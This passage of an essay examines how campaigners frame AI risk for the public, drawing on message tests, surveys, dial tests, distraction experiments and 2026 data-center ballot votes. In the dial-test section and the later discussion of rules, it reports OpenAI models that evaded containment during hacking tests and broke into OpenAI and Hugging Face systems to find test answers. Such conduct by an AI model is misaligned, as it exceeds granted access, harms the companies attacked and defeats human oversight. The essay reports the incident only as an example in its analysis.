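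The theory has had trouble with replication. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students wrote about either their own deaths or watching television, then judged the writers of two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical. Students who had written about death preferred the favourable writer by a wider margin. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in 17 laboratories and found no such effect, even in laboratories that had followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected to how the project handled its smaller samples. But even a successful replication would have shown only that people favour their country more strongly after thinking about death, not that they dismiss warnings about AI.

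The message test also fits this explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which kill people in large numbers, did better than messages about inequality, which need not mention death. When people in the focus groups talked about children, they kept bringing up two real suicides linked to chatbots. Health campaigns often warn of death, and the review of fear appeals found that such appeals usually work. In surveys, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which would be surprising if people couldn't engage with the subject.

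Thoughts of death could still put people off before they start reading. Participants in experiments read what researchers give them, while everyone else can scroll past. Avoidance might therefore affect who opens an article more than how readers respond to it, but none of these studies measured who chose to read.

Another proposed reason is exponential growth bias, the well-established tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, as the owner of Kurzweil's lake did. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public, because its plot depends on AI research speeding itself up.

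That is plausible for *AI 2027*, but it doesn't explain why a one-line message ranked low, since readers can understand one without extrapolating a curve. The public also hasn't always expected slow progress. In the 2018 survey, Americans expected powerful AI decades sooner than the experts did. And some of the scenario's sharpest critics understood exponential growth, including Newman, who objected that something would interrupt it.

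The third explanation is the self-reference effect. In the classic 1977 experiment, people answered a question about each adjective in a list, such as whether it rhymed with another word or whether it described them. They later remembered more of the adjectives when the question had been about themselves. Later studies confirmed the effect many times, but it concerns memory, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why people don't engage with dangers they have never experienced or can't relate to themselves.

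They need evidence about personal relevance, which comes from a different line of research and is less convenient for them. In the exam experiment, personal relevance made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, but made neither more memorable. If the public finds the case for extinction risk weak, making it feel personal could make it less persuasive.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction from AI is unlikely, or can't see what they could do about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which the public considers catastrophic risks from AI improbable. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and the loss of many local jobs a 60% chance could find the message about jobs more compelling because of those estimates alone, without any defence mechanism. An advocate who thinks the estimates are wrong has to supply evidence as well as a more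 relatable subject.

### Other lists, other winners

In the same month, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 people about 16 possible harms from AI. The group reported that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and that the remaining concerns were close together. None of the three was a theme in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. In their earlier survey in five countries, in June 2025, slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%).

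A British trial produced yet another ranking of harms. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, had proposed in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* to have different people read about different harms, and to record both their intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition. This design avoids the main weakness of the American test, because nobody has to choose between harms.

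*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, reports results from a sample of 3,467 British adults. Environmental damage scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index sets the top harm at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The post is not perfectly reliable, since it credits Trippenbach and colleagues with a theory about stories needing heroes that is not in their paper.

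The American test had no messages about the environment, and one might have beaten the winner. "Jobs and children" was the best pair from a list of six, so it may not be what the public cares about most. Extinction's low ranking is better supported, because it came last in two countries with two different methods. Some campaigners have responded by moving extinction later in their message instead of dropping it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with harms such as job loss and leaving catastrophe until the end.

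### Political speeches about jobs

A message about jobs can outperform other messages without changing what people want from their governments. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

Participants read either a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician or no statement. The optimistic politician expected automation and AI to bring higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote them. The pessimistic politician expected fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A third mentioned both possibilities and made both promises. No group received neutral information about AI and work.

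Most people were worried before they read the statements. Two-thirds thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows, in percentage points, how the statements changed these answers.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
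|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Mixed | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

People who read the pessimistic speech became more likely to want something done and to give lost jobs as the reason. But they were no more willing to sign anything, and their demand for particular policies grew little. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly whichever speech people read, including the optimistic one. The clearest exception was a tax on robots, which had more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

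Battiston and colleagues found that optimistic and mixed speeches about AI reduced people's willingness to mobilise, while a warning about jobs neither raised nor lowered willingness to sign. Their conclusion that politicising AI reduces willingness to mobilise is therefore less discouraging for campaigners who plan to warn about jobs.

Stated willingness was a poor guide to behaviour. About 43% of the full sample said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said yes. This gap shows how much to discount a survey that only asks people what would make them act. The polling company would not allow the link to appear until the end of the survey, so some people may have forgotten or lost interest. The researchers could not match the signatures to the speeches, so even this large experiment can't show which message produced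 the most action.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have influenced the result, but the effects of a three-paragraph speech might well have faded anyway.

The speeches also did not make people more worried about their own jobs, although they raised concern about jobs in general. Participants' estimates of their own chance of losing work to automation or AI within five years did not differ significantly between the groups. Psychologists and economists often find this gap between general and personal concern, and it fits older research in which voters' policy views had little to do with their own material interests.

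Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points, compared with about one point in the full sample. The researchers looked at many subgroups, so this could be due to chance, but older Americans also responded strongly in the 18-message test. Trippenbach and colleagues identified a promising audience they call "World Guardians", who are slightly older and better off than average. These people feel fairly secure in their own jobs but are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

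Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and others that was much more personal than a speech about the labour market. Workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. This changed their support for policies that restrict technology, such as regulating AI or taxing automation, but not their support for ordinary redistribution. A worker who has just watched a machine do her job can see more easily how a tax on the machine might protect her than how higher benefits would.

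## Whether concern about jobs and children carries over to superintelligence

Many campaigners who talk to the public about jobs and children are more afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. They hope to start with harms that people already recognise and then raise the risk of catastrophe. The strategy depends on concern carrying over from a familiar harm to a less familiar one. For example, a mother who worries that AI will take her son's job might start to worry that nobody will be able to control AI.

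Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked jobs first and extinction last, argue that campaigns about everyday harms would move AI up the list of public problems and create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce catastrophic risks. The mother would not have to change her mind about superintelligence, but the rules she demanded for her son's sake would have to restrain it too. A law that pays for him to retrain would not do that.

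Some of the evidence comes from internet searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. They rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout. So harm to young people apparently made the public curious about regulation but not about extinction. Some searchers may only have been following the news, and others may have wanted rules for teenagers' chatbots, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

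People can also hold several worries about AI without one causing another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues that concern about present harms rarely competes with concern about extreme ones. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest why the same people might hold both. In their view, the public sees AI as one of many pressures that make life less secure, and people who distrust institutions tend to distrust AI as well. A person's distrust of AI companies may make her fear both for her job and for humanity. If so, making her more worried about her job need not change her view of superintelligence.

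### The dial tests

Engagious, a research firm, tried the whole sequence on American focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like. Engagious ran separate tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and ended up recommending this order:

1. current problems, such as jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy;
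2. a recent case in which AI models escaped their developer's control;
3. future dangers, from people who use AI to cause catastrophes to AI that threatens humanity by itself;
4. specific rules that the government should adopt.

The original plan did not include the second step. Engagious expected that starting with current worries would make a script credible enough to introduce catastrophe. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script supported the catastrophic part with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though they were concerned about present harms.

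The firm then found a better example in an incident that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal hacking tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of this incident. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". In July, respondents had considered the future dangers conjecture or fearmongering, but in August they found them plausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

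The summary gives no sample sizes or scores, so readers cannot tell how large the "sizable" effect was. The second script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which respondents did not believe of themselves, with a description of AI as "dehumanizing," and it included an admission that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film. Any of these changes could have contributed to the effect. More news coverage is a less likely explanation, because most respondents learned about the incident from the script.

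The incident suits the argument for AI risk because, by OpenAI's account, the models broke in mainly to find answers to their test, which makes it an example of harm through indifference. But respondents still brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned science fiction. Some may simply have become more frightened of a robot rebellion. A listener also needs further reasons to get from a break-in at a software company to human extinction.

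In the first round, respondents supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a result that matters more for Trippenbach and colleagues' version of the strategy. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals in the second round liked the rules but expected companies to break them, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. If larger samples gave the same result, campaigners could win agreement to safety rules without persuading anyone that AI might end humanity, though they would still have to get people to care enough to act.

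Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised much better health, longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. Respondents did not believe many of these promises. Parents' hopes for an "infinitely patient tutor" did not make the script persuasive, since respondents doubted that AI would be one. The promises were as personal as Kurzweil's, so personal stakes were evidently not enough to persuade people. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a possible reason in remarks that Willison (2026) quoted that August. He said that most people find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive, because they have come to suspect that companies and governments are always looking for new ways to cheat them. Amodei was also defending himself against the charge that his warnings had given AI a bad name. The comparison between scripts was uneven, since Engagious had rewritten its safety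 script between rounds and considered the optimistic one weak, and a committed optimist might have written a better one.

### Whether extinction stories distract

Other critics have the opposite concern, that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk from AI seriously, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm.

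Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

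The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, in points, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
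| Impact of immediate harms if they happened | 1 to 10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests of effects that do not exist would produce about 3.5 statistically significant results by chance.

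The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they made immediate harms seem less serious. The fall of 0.42 in May, which only just missed significance after the correction, is the best evidence for the critics, but it did not reappear in June with a larger sample. Hoes and Gilardi say roughly this in their results, that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fairer summary than their title.

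The experiments do not fully answer the critics, though, because participants can give every danger a high score, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Coverage of extinction risk could displace coverage of bias even if readers took bias just as seriously as before. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate should not be "either-or", but avoiding that choice may be harder for a parliamentary committee than for a reader.

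Participants thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than immediate harms, and less likely to cause one. But they rated the two about equally significant if they were to happen, a result that recalls the experiment on birds in oil ponds. Perhaps they did not picture a catastrophe as much worse, or perhaps a scale that stops at 10 left them no room to rate it much higher.

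Campaigners who start with jobs need to know whether concern about immediate harms carries over to extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, because one group read only about immediate harms, but their article concentrates on whether extinction warnings distract from those harms. Their data are public, so someone else could look. In February, extinction headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of immediate harm as well, which is a hint that concern can spread from the larger danger to the smaller one. Concern may not spread from job loss to extinction in the same way. A machine that could end humanity could presumably also write fake news, but being able to write fake news doesn't imply that much power.

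### Data centers on the ballot

Personal stakes did produce action on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on whether to restrict data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). It won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

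Voters on data center ballot measures were mostly thinking about their own surroundings. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida says that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and 77% of voters sided against the data centers.

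Towns where residents have already organised a vote are not typical, so the margin could exaggerate the opposition elsewhere, though polls suggest not by much. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) reports that 70% of registered voters in a July Fox News poll opposed a data center in their own community. Quinnipiac University found 72% in September.

The votes fit the older research on self-interest, because the personal stake had an obvious link to the policy. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". A resident who thinks a data center will raise her electricity bill can see how a ban would help her. She needs no help from other countries, and she can act in a few seconds on a ballot she already has. A campaign against superintelligence has almost none of these advantages.

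*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a network of political groups on the industry's side that spent millions on the elections and achieved little. One of its major donors was Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, to whom Yudkowsky had written in 1996. In Ohio, all ten cities and villages that a local campaign had supported changed their charters to restrict large data centers.

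The direct effect on AI safety rules was close to nothing. The measures dealt with zoning, construction and town charters. The winning candidates whom Ruddock describes wanted to pause construction, end tax breaks or let states regulate the buildings. None of those proposals would require a company to test a model or report that one had escaped. One Texan organiser told Ruddock that data centers "felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down", a complaint about schools closing while the state gave tax breaks to technology companies. A company could answer most of these objections by paying for its own electricity and cleaning up its water, and its data center could still train a superintelligence just as well.

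The votes might still have indirect effects. If enough places refuse data centers, companies will have less computing power than they planned and AI may develop more slowly, but companies may also build in the next county or another country. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would get so many subpoenas that they would have to "plant new forests" for the paper, and hearings could cover more than electricity. So far, these effects are only possibilities.

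### How AI ranks among public problems

The autumn polls show the difference between agreement and salience more clearly than the 2023 surveys did. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects results from Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and Gallup.

| What people said | Share | Pollster and month |
|---|---|---|
| AI guardrails are important | 91% of adults | Quinnipiac, September |
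| They support independent safety standards even if these slow AI down | 86% of adults | Quinnipiac, September |
| AI is among the most important issues for their vote | 35% of adults | AP-NORC, October |
| Data center construction is extremely important to their vote for Congress | 30% of registered voters | Gallup, October |

In the AP-NORC survey, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the Iran war. People could evidently choose several issues, since these figures and the 35% for AI add up to 337%, so the 35% does not show that a third of Americans are voting on AI. Data centers also trailed when people rated issues separately. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that half of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of health care.

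Senior congressional staff had noticed even less voter interest in the spring. In Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of them expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The staff answered before the Hugging Face incident and were guessing about other people's priorities. But a senator who listened to them would have had little reason to spend time on AI rules, no matter how many voters told pollsters they liked such rules.

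Local campaigners drew attention to data centers by connecting them to the cost of living, which was already one of the public's top concerns. Campaigners who talk about jobs similarly connect AI to the economy. This is a sensible way to get people to listen, but they may remain interested in those problems rather than in AI itself. If bills fall or unemployment stays low, people could lose interest in AI even as the models become more dangerous.

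### Whether to state the main fear

In a 2025 essay on courage, Nate Soares urged people who fear superintelligence to say so plainly and without embarrassment. He argued that listeners react very differently to a speaker who seems ashamed of the concern than to one who treats it as common sense. On this view, a campaigner who talks about unemployment for twenty minutes and only then hesitantly mentions extinction leads the audience to see that concern as slightly disreputable.

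Keeping quiet about extinction also misleads listeners, who learn about a danger partly from how experts talk. If researchers who fear extinction talk in public only about jobs, a reasonable listener will conclude that experts are mainly worried about jobs, and the researchers will be at fault for that mistake.

Campaigners may also lose trust if they leave out their main concern. A parent who joined a campaign about chatbots and schoolwork, then discovered that its leaders cared mostly about stopping superintelligence, might well feel deceived, which would break Yudkowsky's 1999 rule for honest omission. If Amodei is right that the public already suspects manipulation, the discovery would also confirm her suspicion. Damien Sullivan warned in 1996 that readers who find one claim silly will hold it against the rest, so the risk is greater if campaigners use a familiar harm that they do not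 think is very serious.

Campaigners who prefer to focus on familiar harms can rightly reply that these harms are real. Bereaved parents and unemployed graduates deserve help whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence, and nobody who campaigns for them is hiding anything. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people in AI safety, who are unusual in having been moved to act by a warning of mortal danger, wrongly expect it to move everyone else.

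The disagreement is partly about who is speaking. A trade union can campaign sincerely about jobs, as Soares does about extinction. They can make different arguments and still be candid, as long as each is open about its own reasons. The difficult case is a speaker who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs because of a poll.

The Engagious script avoids that difficulty because it begins with jobs and gets to the threat to humanity a few minutes later. An argument's order can be tactical without being dishonest. It is unclear whether this order is the best one, since Engagious designed both rounds to start with present harms and did not try starting with catastrophe. The Harvard audience heard the blunt version and moved towards its view, but they had chosen to attend. None of these studies measured how much people trust a campaign after they learn what its leaders fear most, which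 would be the most useful thing to know.

### Rules that would serve both concerns

Being candid about motives matters less when either concern would justify a rule on its own. A campaigner who wants incident reporting mainly because AI models might escape can still honestly recommend it to a parent because of the harm chatbots do to teenagers. The first five rows below come from the list that Engagious tested, and the judgements in the other columns are rough.

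| Rule | Jobs, children and bills | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of AI systems | Helps if the tests cover harm to users | Helps if they cover models that companies keep for themselves |
| Duty to report incidents | Helps | Helps |
| A "kill switch" for use in a crisis | Little effect | Helps if people notice the crisis in time |
| Tighter export controls on AI chips | Little effect | May slow foreign developers, but not American ones |
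| Local control over data centers | Helps with bills and pollution | Little effect unless many places refuse |
| Retraining or guaranteed work | Helps | No effect |
| Age limits for companion chatbots | Helps | No effect |
| Ban on superintelligence | Protects jobs that only such an AI could take | Helps if governments can enforce it |

Whether a rule serves both purposes depends on its details. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident only internally, so a law requiring tests before a company sold a model would have protected children from a bad chatbot but would not have covered this model. A duty to report incidents would have applied to both. A kill switch helps only once someone notices the problem, and OpenAI did not detect what its models were doing until about a week after they had broken into Hugging Face.

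Politicians who respond to fear about jobs may choose policies that deal only with jobs. In Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, Representative Greg Casar says that voters' "number one" worry about AI is whether it will ruin their own or their children's economic future. He said this while announcing a plan to keep Americans in work if AI replaced a large number of jobs. The plan is a reasonable response to that worry, but it would not affect the development of superintelligence.

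### Bernie Sanders's combined case

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, tried to put both concerns into one law. On 25 March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to immediately stop the construction and expansion of AI data centers. According to MINT Research's summary, the ban would end only when AI was safe and effective, workers shared in the gains, and data centers did not raise utility prices or damage communities and the environment.

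Because the bill joins its conditions with "and", a voter who cares only about her electricity costs would also be supporting a ban that stays in place until AI is safe. She would not need to accept any premise of the argument for an intelligence explosion. The bill is therefore a clear example of the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, because it combines a visible local target with a safety condition.

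The ban's weakness is that legislators can separate its conditions. If the companies offered to pay for new power stations and put money into a fund for workers, much of the public's reason for supporting the ban would disappear, and Congress could settle for those two concessions and drop the safety condition. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as "safe", which researchers disagree about far more than they do about electricity bills. Meanwhile, companies could keep training better models in their existing data centers or build new ones abroad.

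Sanders may also make the idea easier for Republicans to reject. Many conservatives will distrust a proposal from a socialist before reading it, so opinion could split by values as it did in the nanotechnology experiment. Opposition to data centers has so far crossed party lines, with conservatives and liberals campaigning together in Ohio. Conservatives in the dial tests accepted specific safety rules, somewhat grudgingly, when the script didn't link the rules to a party.

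In September 2026 Sanders and Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI, according to an article in Reason that November. Casar has since called on Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in Good's argument. Such a ban would address loss of control much more directly than a limit on data centers. But a voter who joined the campaign because of her electricity bill would have no reason to insist on it in a negotiation unless someone had explained its purpose to her.
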